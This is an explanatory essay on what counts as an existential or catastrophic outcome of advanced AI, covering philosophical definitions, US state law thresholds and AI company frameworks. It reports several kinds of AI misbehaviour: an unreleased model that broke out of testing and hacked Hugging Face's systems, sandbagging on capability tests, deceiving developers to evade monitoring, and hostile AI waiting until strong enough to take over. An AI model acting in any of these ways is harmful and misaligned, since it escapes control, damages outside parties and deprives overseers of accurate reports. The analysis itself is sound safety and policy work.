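# What counts as a catastrophic outcome of advanced AI, and why people disagree

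## What the word catastrophe has been taken to mean

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI use the word catastrophe for very different outcomes, from the death of every human to a comfortable future in which humans no longer decide anything. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that ends humanity's future or permanently destroys most of its value, and an existential risk is the risk of such an event. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002. Other philosophers have redefined it several times since, mostly because the older wording classified some particular future oddly or left its status unclear. All the definitions include an asteroid that kills everyone, but they differ on futures in which people survive, and advanced AI could produce many such futures.

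In one possible future, AI systems run the economy, the armies and the governments, and humans live healthy, comfortable lives but can never again change who is in charge. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, presents something close to this as a likely result if the present course of AI development soon leads to human-level systems. In that scenario, the AIs care at least slightly about human welfare, and people survive with whatever quality of life a small share of resources allows. Nearly all the rest of the reachable universe goes to others.

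People disagree about whether a future outside human control would be doom or a success. Nesov (2025), in *Levels of Doom*, observed that readers take "disempowerment" either to imply extinction or to describe a good outcome, and that many people already feel both powerless and all right. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* takes the intermediate position that such a future need not be doom, though making it turn out well looks extremely hard.

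The ambiguity also affects probability estimates. In an interview recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, put the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, where doom meant the destruction of much of what humanity values. Comparing that figure with another person's probability of extinction doesn't show how far the two disagree. In the discussion of *I don't really care about preserving status-quo humanity*, one participant had defined doom as a universe full of AI with no moral worth. Another asked whether it would still be doom if the machines left the Earth untouched, protected it from extinction and took only the rest of the universe, and concluded that the word is no good for predictions.

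### Lost potential

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) classifies risks by how many people they affect and how badly. Existential risks are global in scope and "terminal" in intensity, meaning that they kill their victims or permanently cripple the lives those victims could have had. The paper defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be horrible, but it would not be an existential risk, because humanity could recover from it.

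He then sorted the outcomes into four groups, with names suggested by a T. S. Eliot poem. Bangs are sudden extinctions. In a crunch, humans live on but never develop into "posthumanity", his word for a society of technologically enhanced beings. In a shriek, they reach posthumanity but achieve only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. Whimpers are slow declines in which a posthuman civilisation loses the things people value. AI appears in two groups because a superintelligence with badly chosen goals might kill everyone (a bang) or take over and carry out those goals (a shriek).

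Bostrom admitted that nobody can identify the shrieks without first knowing what is desirable. In his example, if "desirable" means good for the people alive today, then even a smooth passage to a posthuman world eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because nearly everyone alive today would die first without some breakthrough in life extension. He left that problem open. He also noted that bangs are bad only if being alive is not worse than never existing.

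In a 2013 paper in the journal *Global Policy* Bostrom tightened the wording. An existential risk was now one that threatened either to end intelligent life from Earth too early or to bring about "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The four groups got plainer names, built around technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has come close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly reach:

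- Human extinction, where humanity dies out before maturity.
- Permanent stagnation, where humanity survives but never gets there.
- Flawed realisation, where humanity gets there in a form that is dismally and irremediably bad.
- Subsequent ruination, where humanity gets there with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

If the comfortable, powerless future belongs on this list, it probably belongs under flawed realisation. That depends on how bad a future must be to count as "dismally" flawed, which anyone applying the definition has to judge for themselves.

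Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, shortened the definition to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He sorted the outcomes by what becomes permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an intact civilisation stuck in a terrible form. According to a guide to these terms by the research group Convergence Analysis, Ord deliberately left the threshold vague, but meant that most of the potential must be lost and very little remain. His definition does not require anyone to suffer. If humanity could do far better than it does now, then anything that froze the present state of the world forever would count. Ord compared this to parents deciding not to educate a child, who feels no immediate pain but whose life may already be damaged beyond repair. He also included dystopias that people choose, such as a world where humans deliberately replace themselves with machines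 that turn out to have no feelings.

So on Ord's account, an outcome can be a catastrophe even if people are comfortable in it or consented to it. He also does not confine the value at stake to human beings. *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes his explanation that the focus on humanity does not exclude the value of the environment or of other animals.

Convergence Analysis also criticized two common mistakes. Writers say "existential risk" when they mean the catastrophe itself, so a phrase like "a one in ten thousand chance of causing an existential risk" has no clear meaning. They also confuse existential catastrophes with global catastrophic risks, a much wider class that includes any serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. The death and dollar thresholds in AI laws are closer to this wider class.

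### From potential to expected value

Ord declined to define exactly how the possible futures add up to a "potential", but five years before the book he had helped write a definition that avoids the word. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) first considered the simplest definition, that an existential catastrophe is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. Their counterexample is a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and everybody dies. Under the simple definition the eruption is the catastrophe, although the regime did most of the damage when it took power.

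Bostrom's definition covers that case well, because humanity loses its potential when the regime takes over. The definition is harder to apply if humanity has a slight chance of escaping. It seems wrong to deny that the takeover is an existential catastrophe, since people would have the same reasons to prevent it. But it is odd to call it one if humanity does later get free, because then the loss was never permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord traced the difficulty to treating potential as something a civilisation either has or lacks. They proposed instead to call an event an existential catastrophe if it leads to "the loss of a large fraction of expected value".

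Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a free future is worth 100, life under the regime is worth 0, and freedom looked certain before the takeover. If the regime leaves a 10% chance of escape, the expected value after the takeover is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10. The takeover has removed 90 of the 100, so it is a catastrophe whether or not humanity later escapes. If escape then becomes impossible, the remaining 10 is lost too, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count that as a second existential catastrophe. If humanity escapes, expected value rises from 10 back to 100. They called such an event an existential eucatastrophe, after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

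"Value" in this definition means whatever people care about and want in the world. Anyone can therefore use the definition, but it doesn't settle what is valuable, so two people can apply it correctly to the comfortable, powerless future and reach opposite conclusions. For cases where everyone dies, Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised writers to say "extinction risk", which needs no explanation.

### Greaves's survey

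*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), by the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, is the fullest treatment of these choices. Greaves also began with extinction, and she criticized the obvious definition before replacing it.

"The extinction of the human species" fails as a definition of catastrophe partly because humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe. An extinction that came as late as physics permits would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision, so the definition has to refer to early extinction. The word "species" is also a mistake. Humans might evolve into something biologists would class as a different species, or an artificial intelligence might replace them. Greaves argued that, from an impartial point of view, neither event need be a catastrophe, provided the successors share the high intelligence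 and high sentience (the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad) that make humans special among the Earth's animals. The definition shouldn't depend on location either, since people who had settled comfortably on other planets would lose nothing essential if the Earth became uninhabitable. But an unrelated alien civilisation far away would not make up for the end of life that began on Earth.

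Greaves's wording refers to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life, while Bostrom's omits "sentient". A galaxy populated only by intelligent machines that felt nothing would therefore count as extinction under Greaves's wording but not under Bostrom's, where one would have to condemn it as a loss of potential.

Even the repaired definition is too narrow for Greaves's purpose. It excludes a nuclear war that leaves a few survivors at subsistence level forever, a permanent world dictatorship under which most people have very bad lives, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the planet can feed. These outcomes belong with extinction because they are about as bad, so Greaves asked which other events come close to extinction in badness.

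#### What in fact happens and what was to be expected

Philosophers distinguish between judging an event ex post, by how things actually turn out, and ex ante, by how things could be expected to turn out at the time. On the ex post definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that actually leads to the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. If a dictatorship took over the world with the help of AI, nobody living under it could be certain that the takeover was an existential catastrophe in this sense, because the dictatorship might still fall.

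Greaves found a stranger consequence of the ex post definition, which involves small events. Helping someone across the road changes the timing of other people's lives, and so, eventually, who is born. If this led by some untraceable route to a permanent dictatorship a century later, then helping that person was an existential catastrophe under the ex post definition. She thought this result was arguably odd rather than fatal to the definition. Counting only the harm contained in the event itself, in the way that the deaths are part of what people mean by the Boxing Day tsunami, would avoid the result. But it would also exclude extinction, since nearly all of the loss from extinction comes in the centuries after it. Requiring the harm to be reasonably predictable is another option, but it would make the definition nearly the same as the ex ante version.

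The ex ante version needs probabilities, and Greaves preferred evidential ones, meaning those the evaluator's evidence supports, whatever the evaluator believes. It also needs a rule for adjusting them when one supposes that an event occurs. Updating on the event as if it were news gives the wrong answer in some cases. For example, the discovery that a dictatorship people had hoped to overthrow is permanent is terrible news, but it does no damage that the takeover had not already done. Greaves therefore used counterfactual imaging, in which one works out what would follow if the event happened and leaves unchanged the probability of anything the event does not cause.

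#### The test and its fraction

Let V be the value of the future and p the evaluator's probabilities before the event. Write p_C for those probabilities adjusted, by imaging, to the supposition that event C happens, and p_X for the same probabilities adjusted to the supposition that humanity goes extinct at once and without pain. C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

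where E stands for expected value and α is a large fraction below 1. The left side is the expected value that the event removes. The bracket on the right is what immediate, painless extinction would remove. In words, an event passes the test if it costs more than the fraction α of what extinction would cost.

Suppose the future is worth 100 more than extinction, and an event cuts that to 40. The loss of 60 is an existential catastrophe at α = 0.5, where the threshold is 50, but not at α = 0.9, where the threshold is 90. Greaves suggested 90% but added that 50% would also be reasonable, arguing that the concept is vague and its definition may as well be vague in the same place. Ord's remark that very little of the potential remains fits the higher figure better. The test compares differences in value, so it doesn't need a natural zero. If every value in the example were 1,000 higher, including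 the value of extinction, the event would still remove 60 out of 100.

If the 40 stands for the comfortable, powerless future, two people could agree on every fact about that future and on exactly how good it is, and still disagree about whether it is a catastrophe. They would be disagreeing about what the word means, but this would have practical effects for anyone who follows maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. It would not have these effects if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to one very high value (a claim called Dichotomy), because few would then have a value near 40.

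Greaves also required the loss to be permanent, to keep attention on realistic cases. Without that condition, the definition could cover a case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of them in torment, and then dies, after which the world goes back to normal. The loss of expected value could be as large as in extinction, but people don't actually worry about anything like this. Her preferred definition is an event that causes "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity".

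Greaves also reconsidered the word "potential" and concluded that it adds nothing. If it means the best future that remains possible, hardly anything ever destroys it. In her example, a dictatorship has a 1% chance of being overthrown, so the best future is still possible even though the takeover is plainly a disaster. If potential means how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as it could, dictatorships don't count as destroying it, since they are bad precisely because humanity will not act wisely. The word works only if it means expected value, and Greaves would rather say that directly.

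#### The assumption underneath

The test assumes that extinction would be enormously bad. Greaves made this assumption openly, for simplicity, and listed the people who reject it. It follows easily from totalism, the view that a world's goodness is the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives in it, because early extinction removes a vast number of lives from the sum. It is much less clear on "person-affecting" views, according to which making people well off matters but little or nothing is lost when people never come to exist. People who give preventing suffering a very strong priority over creating happiness may not think extinction is bad at all. Others believe that humans harm animals so much that the world would be better without humans.

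For such people the test gives strange results. Someone who values the future at only 2 more than extinction would have to call an event that removed 1.5 of that value an existential catastrophe at α = 0.5. If the future is worse than extinction, say at −10, the threshold falls to −5, and an event that changes nothing passes the test because 0 is greater than −5. Greaves accepted that her definitions pick out very bad events only if extinction is very bad. She thought people who deny that extinction is very bad could still want the concept, since many of them would be appalled by a permanent dictatorship, but they would need a different measure, which she left them to design.

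### Endpoints and criteria

A different approach defines catastrophe by describing the bad outcomes, without reference to their total value. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual paper by Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026), treats existential catastrophe as any of three endpoints. Human extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. Irreversible civilisational collapse means that humanity has permanently lost the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation, although people may survive. Permanent human disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way of regaining it, which could happen even while people are healthy and prosperous.

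The endpoints can overlap, so the chance of an existential catastrophe depends on how often they occur together. If each of the three has a 5% chance, the total is 5% if they always occur together and 15% if they never do. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no estimates of their own. They hold that permanence needs separate evidence, since a collapse can be long without being irreversible, and that a low chance of recovery is different from no chance. Greaves disagrees, and counts a takeover as a catastrophe on the day it happens even if there is a 1% chance of escape.

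Their list depends on value judgements more than it appears to. They concede that a loss of influence is existential only if it is extensive enough to curtail humanity's future potential, and that deciding which forms of influence matter is partly a moral question. They also assume, in their treatment of extinction, that no successor carries humanity's prospects forward, and they note that anyone who drops this assumption would have to revise the classification.

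Most of the disagreement in this literature is over which of three rules to use for calling a future catastrophic. Under the extinction criterion, a future is catastrophic if humans die out early. This rule is the easiest of the three to apply, and it ignores how they die out. A reader of *Levels of Doom* recalled Twitter polls that asked people to sort futures into categories such as "doom", "bloom" and "gloom". In one of those futures, everyone now living has a happy life and dies of old age, but no more babies are born. The extinction criterion counts that future as a catastrophe, but not one in which humans live on comfortably without power.

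Under the control criterion, a future is catastrophic if humans permanently lose the power to decide what happens. This reverses both the emphasis and the second of those verdicts. But the word "humans" is ambiguous. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three cases: AI systems seize power, a small group of people uses AI to disempower everyone else, or the world grows too complex for anyone to understand and steer. In the second case, some humans are still in control. Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how widely influence would have to be spread among people for humanity as a whole to have it.

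Under the value criterion, which underlies the definitions of Cotton-Barratt and Ord and of Greaves, a future is catastrophic if most of the value it could have had is lost. A future in which people are numerous, free and content can therefore be a catastrophe if they have settled for a small part of what was possible, and a future with no humans might not be one. Greaves pointed out that moral disagreement remains even when the definition contains no value terms. People who use the extinction criterion will agree about which events are catastrophes but still argue about how bad those events are. Under the value criterion, a catastrophe is very bad by definition, so people argue about which events are catastrophes. She saw no clear advantage for discussion in either approach.

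## Thresholds counted in deaths and dollars

American state laws on advanced AI avoid the argument about extinction, control and value by setting a harm threshold, a fixed number of deaths, injuries or dollars in damage above which an event counts as catastrophic. An official can apply the threshold without deciding what the future is worth. It also covers harms far smaller than any in the previous section, since an accident in a single building could cross it.

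### The definition in California's SB 53

*California SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on September 29, 2025. It covers developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, assess each new model against it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

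Under the statute, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two harms. One is the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

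- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form. It also excludes harm that a model causes together with other software, if the model did not contribute materially. The remaining exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, so a lawful military operation that relied on a frontier model would fall outside the definition however many people it killed.

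An earlier draft of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, a draft also covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Legislators widened the definition by lowering the number of people, and narrowed it by dropping schemes and courses of conduct. If a model stole $100 million a month for a year, the draft might have covered the thefts as one course of conduct, but under the final text someone would have to show that they were a single incident.

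SB 53 also requires a state department to recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk. Unless legislators revise that definition, inflation will slowly lower its $1 billion threshold in real terms.

### New York, Illinois, the EU and OpenAI

New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025, but an amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the original text. The new definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), repeats California's numbers, conduct and exclusions almost word for word. So does the definition in Illinois SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three definitions virtually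 identical. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027.

The states differ more in what they require of companies. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while Illinois gives it 72 hours from when it has good reason to believe one has happened. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) adds that Illinois alone requires an annual independent audit, starting in 2028, and that its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

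The European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) addresses "systemic risk" without setting a fixed number of deaths. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter describe the code as a voluntary tool that providers of the most advanced models can use to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that a provider must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A provider must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and then decide whether the total risk is acceptable.

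*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for AI companies by the research organisation METR, draws mainly on the code. It describes loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which can happen without any deaths. This description is about control of a model, while the control criterion is about who decides what happens in the world. A company could lose track of one harmless copy of a chatbot, which would satisfy the description without changing who runs the world. Or every company could keep a working off switch for its models while governments and businesses came to depend on them too heavily to switch them off. People who study loss of control have both kinds of case in mind. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025)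 describes concerns that range from a model rapidly copying itself out of a company's computers to gradual disempowerment.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for its most dangerous systems, covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Even the low ends of those ranges are about 40 times California's threshold for people and 200 times its threshold for dollars. "Economic damage" is also broader than property damage, since it could include lost wages and lost trade.

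OpenAI published its other policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to show how it complies with California and EU law. The risks it covers include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. It leaves serious injuries out of the count of 50, although California's statute includes them. Its loss-of-control category combines the EU's wording about directing and shutting down a model with California's list of crimes. It also states that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

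The older policy may soon change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting it. OpenAI was still applying it in September, when the company's *Path to Astra* placed its model Astra at the highest level for cybersecurity risk.

| Text | Harm that counts | Place of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident | Counts only if it leads to that much harm |
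| EU code | No fixed number | Providers must always assess it |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | One of the concerns behind the category for AI that improves itself |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident | A category of its own |

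### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes the incident as a hack by an autonomous agent during testing. The incident is a useful test of the Californian definition because the conduct fits easily, but it is harder to show that the harm meets the threshold.

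The definition covers developing and using a model as well as deploying one, so it can apply to OpenAI's unreleased model if training it took enough computing power. An intrusion into another company's systems is a cyberattack. OpenAI might argue that its staff were supervising the test, and a court would then have to decide whether the supervision was meaningful. But a model that leaves its test environment and attacks an outside company has probably also evaded its developer's control, and the definition requires only one of the listed kinds of conduct.

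The intrusion would meet the casualty threshold only if it contributed materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Breaking into a software company's computers doesn't injure anyone directly, so any casualties would have to result from a later event, such as a hospital relying on files that the model had damaged.

An incident can also meet the threshold by causing more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The statute counts intangible property, which should include software and data. Suppose, hypothetically, that Hugging Face had lost data worth $300 million and its customers had lost another $800 million by downloading files the model had altered. The $1.1 billion total would meet the threshold if a court treated all the losses as a single incident, but no incident would if the court treated each customer's loss separately. The statute also doesn't specify whether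 copied data is "lost" while its owner still has the original, or whether the cost of investigating a break-in counts as property damage.

All this concerns actual harm, but SB 53 defines catastrophic risk, which can exist without any harm. If a loss of over $1 billion was a foreseeable and material possibility when OpenAI ran the test, the test posed a catastrophic risk even if the intrusion cost nobody anything. Greaves drew the same distinction between how an event turns out and what was to be expected beforehand, and the statute's definition is based on what was to be expected.

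The duty to report depends on a separate term, "critical safety incident". One kind of incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true. Another is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. A third kind, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The intrusion might therefore have been reportable even with far fewer than 50 casualties.

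The lesson OpenAI drew from the intrusion doesn't depend on the size of the losses. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company concluded that it should not rely only on sandboxes, the sealed environments in which it tests models, to contain highly capable systems. It now thinks the responsible course is to train its most advanced models without live internet access.

### What a fixed number does well and what it misses

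Courts and regulators already know how to count deaths and value lost property. They have no comparable way to apply Greaves's test, which requires estimating how likely each possible course of the whole future is and judging how good it would be. It is hard to imagine Illinois fining a company on that basis, or a company applying the test within 72 hours. A fixed threshold also lets people who disagree about extinction or the moral status of machines support the same law.

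The number is precise, but much of the wording around it is vague. Judges will have to decide what was foreseeable, when a contribution was material and how much human oversight counts as meaningful. Two companies could describe the same danger differently in good faith. Still, courts settle similar questions in other areas of law.

Slow change is harder to capture with a threshold that applies to single incidents. If AI systems contributed to a thousand incidents that each killed exactly 50 people, 50,000 people would die without any incident crossing the threshold. People might also gradually hand decisions over to AI without any incident at all.

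The comfortable future in which humans have no power could fall inside or outside the Californian definition depending on how it came about, even though people could end up in the same position either way. If AI systems seized factories and bank accounts against their owners' will, the property losses would pass $1 billion almost at once, so the takeover would probably count, though as a very large theft. If people lawfully signed over the same power step by step, the model would have evaded nobody's control and committed no crime, so nothing in the definition would apply.

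Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wrote that they would rather have no superintelligence than give up human control of the future to build it, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Neither of OpenAI's sets of numbers measures that loss of control.

The state definitions also don't mention permanence. A city can recover from an attack that kills 60 people, and under any of the definitions in the previous section, that recovery would be a strong reason to deny that the attack was an existential catastrophe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does consider permanence. To decide which dangers to track most closely, the company asks whether the harm would be felt immediately or could not feasibly be remedied. Either is enough, so a sudden harm meets this test even if people could repair it afterwards.

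An accident that kills 60 people is also in the same legal class as the end of humanity. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of killing 60 people and another has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion. The expected number of deaths is 0.6 for the first and 80 million for the second, but both are catastrophic risks if they arise from conduct on the list.

SB 53 allows companies to set thresholds in several tiers, and OpenAI has two. At the "High" level for biology, a model can help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. At the "Critical" level, it can help an expert develop a dangerous new one, or make one with no human involved, and OpenAI warns that this could cause millions of deaths. But these tiers are based on what a model can do, and there is no further tier for outcomes from which humanity could not recover.

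### One word for both scales

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the version before the current one, defined catastrophic risk as any risk of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or of severe harm or death to many people. The definition explicitly included existential risk.

Some people who work on AI safety think this use of "catastrophic" hides what they are worried about. They point out that a bank that loses $500 million has suffered a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, but that this is nothing like the death of everyone. On this view, a company that writes only about "catastrophic" risks can seem to take the worst outcomes seriously without mentioning extinction. A $500 million loss is only half of California's threshold, but an autonomous model that stole $2 billion from a bank would meet it.

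Others prefer the broader word because it makes agreement easier. Someone who finds human extinction far-fetched may readily accept that an AI system could cause a disaster, and the two sides can then work on prevention without first settling whether extinction is plausible. People who take this view concede that listeners may underestimate how bad things could get. "Global catastrophe" is a compromise that excludes the bank, but it is unclear whether even COVID-19 was large enough to qualify.

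A better defence of low thresholds is that an AI system unable to do harm on the smaller scale is probably also unable to cause an existential catastrophe. This seems right for any single system that might kill everyone or seize power by force. It makes the threshold useful for screening, because a developer who shows that a model could not cause a billion dollars of damage has also given good evidence that it could not overthrow a government. The defence is weaker where people lose their influence to many ordinary systems, none of them especially powerful.

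A record of past incidents may not reveal what a system could do. An AI system with hostile goals might behave well until it was strong enough to take over, since a smaller attack would alert people to the danger. There would be no 50-death incident to serve as a warning. Tests of ability could still expose such a system, unless it deliberately did badly on them. OpenAI calls this sandbagging, and its policy is either to find a test that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability.

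## Humans die out and AI successors flourish

In this case no humans remain, and AI systems do science, settle other planets and last for millions of years. These systems are called AI successors because they replace humanity as the beings who shape and inhabit the future. If they had killed everyone in a single attack, California's law would count the attack as a catastrophe because more than 50 people would have died, but the law would not apply if people had stopped having children and the last of them had died of old age.

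Most people would want to know more before judging this future. They might ask whether the successors are conscious, whether they care about anything humans would recognise, and whether humans were killed or chose to die out. It helps to begin with the most favourable version and change one fact at a time.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose that over two centuries people choose to have fewer and fewer children, and the last humans die peacefully in old age. The AIs they leave behind feel pleasure and pain, make friends and argue about philosophy. Greaves takes an impartial view, which gives no extra weight to one's own species. On that view, this need not be a catastrophe, since the successors have the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. It is a catastrophe under the extinction criterion if "humans" means *Homo sapiens*, and also under the control criterion, since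 no humans remain to make decisions.

If the successors were not conscious, they could build the same cities and write the same books, but they would feel nothing. If only well-being matters, and well-being requires feeling, this future would be worth nothing. Ord counted a very similar future as a catastrophe even if people had chosen it. Greaves added an exception in a footnote, which she credits to a discussion with Adam Bales. Unfeeling AI might create large numbers of other beings with good lives, in which case its takeover need not be a catastrophe even though humans were extinct.

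The exception fits awkwardly with her definition of extinction as the premature end of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. If unfeeling machines waited a thousand years before creating anything that could feel, such life would have died out in the meantime. Under her definition, that would be a catastrophe, even though nearly all of the future's value might still lie ahead.

Some people would also find value in a civilisation without feeling, because they care about knowledge or beauty for its own sake. Greaves allows that a large enough loss of value other than well-being could count as a catastrophe, and presumably gains in such value could also make up for a loss. In practice, people who decided to hand over the future might not know whether their AI successors would have feelings, because AI systems trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not they have any.

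Now suppose the successors are conscious again, but all they want is to count grains of sand, which makes them deeply content. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good could rate this among the best possible futures. Many others would think it a waste of a universe, even though every inhabitant is happy.

The last fact to change is how humans died out. If AI systems killed eight billion people, anyone who objects to murder would object to that, whatever the successors did afterwards. But those deaths would make little difference to the total well-being over the whole future. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes Bostrom's conservative estimate that the future could hold at least 10^16 human lives of normal length. Eight billion is less than a millionth of that. Someone who judges futures only by their total value will therefore care far more about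 what the successors are like than about whether they killed anyone, which many people would find hard to accept.

### Descendants made of silicon

The economist Robin Hanson is probably the best-known critic of the idea that humans have a special claim on the future. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson (2023) called AIs a new kind of descendant, humanity's "mind children". He argued that people have children even though they know their descendants may surpass them and come to want different things. He objected to stopping AI research until humans could guarantee full control over the results.

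This is not an argument for letting AIs kill people. Hanson considered a violent AI revolution and thought that, in a mild version, the AIs might only free themselves and leave most other property alone.

In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructed Hanson's argument. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than they fear future humans, because they think AIs are more likely to murder everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would lead to a nearly worthless future. Hanson thinks neither belief is true, and concludes that the extra fear must be an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

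Carlsmith pointed out that the argument depends on the claim that the two beliefs are false. If AIs are more dangerous than future humans, fearing them more is not arbitrary. So much of the dispute is about what the machines would do, rather than whether they matter morally. Many of the people most worried about AI have no objection to silicon minds and would give moral weight to a conscious machine's welfare.

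In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson said that anyone who thinks AIs are far more likely than our human descendants to kill the generations before them is assuming that those descendants are quite safe, even if culture begins to change much faster than it does now. He asked readers how sure they were of that. The question is fair, but the evidence about AIs is no longer purely speculative. An OpenAI model has already broken into another company's systems without anyone asking it to. That is slight evidence against the idea that AIs would respect property as well as people do, although people break into computers too, and an intrusion is far less serious than mass killing.

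People can also dispute the word "descendant". Suppose one family, from a culture unlike yours, were the ancestors of everyone who lived after this century. They might be admirable, but you would probably not feel that your own line was continuing. Most of the world could feel much the same way about AIs built by a few companies. One reply is that these AIs learn from the writing of many millions of people and so inherit something from all of them. Whether that makes them kin probably depends on whether the AIs would see it that way too.

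Others go further than Hanson. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for success), has argued that people should prepare for succession by AI and not resist it. Faggella, in *The Trajectory*, a series of interviews, asks researchers how people should define and create a "worthy successor", which roughly means an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would rather have it than humanity decide the future of life. Someone who accepts this idea could still reject most of the successors that companies might build as unworthy.

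Hanson was one of the guests, and his episode is titled "A Successor Must be Adaptive". In the evolutionary sense, adaptive means good at surviving and spreading. A successor could meet that standard without feeling anything, in which case it would fail Greaves's test.

### Value is Fragile

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could destroy humanity, gave the main reason for expecting successors to be unworthy. In his 2009 essay "Value is Fragile", he argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals inherited reliably and in detail from humans. He reasoned that human values have many parts, and that losing any one of several would ruin the future even if all the others survived.

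Boredom is one of Yudkowsky's examples. Minds that shared nearly all human values but had no objection to repetition might work out the single best experience and replay it until the stars went out. Another example is caring about the world outside one's own head. Minds that lacked this could give themselves the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend without doing either. A third is consciousness, without which there would be nobody for the future to be good for. In each case the successors resemble humans in almost every respect, but Yudkowsky thinks the future is still close to worthless.

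He did not claim that every loss is fatal, and he does not insist on human bodies. In an interview with Faggella, he described a good future as one with "conscious beings who care about each other who are having fun". An AI successor could in principle meet that description, and the dispute is about how likely this is.

In his 2025 essay "Varieties of Doom", John David Pressman, a writer who also builds AI agents, tried to estimate how likely AIs developed along present lines would be to have each trait in Yudkowsky's description. He also included some traits from "Value is Fragile".

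| Trait | Probability | Pressman's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| They are conscious | 0.8 | Language models already show signs of self-awareness, though whether they feel anything is unclear |
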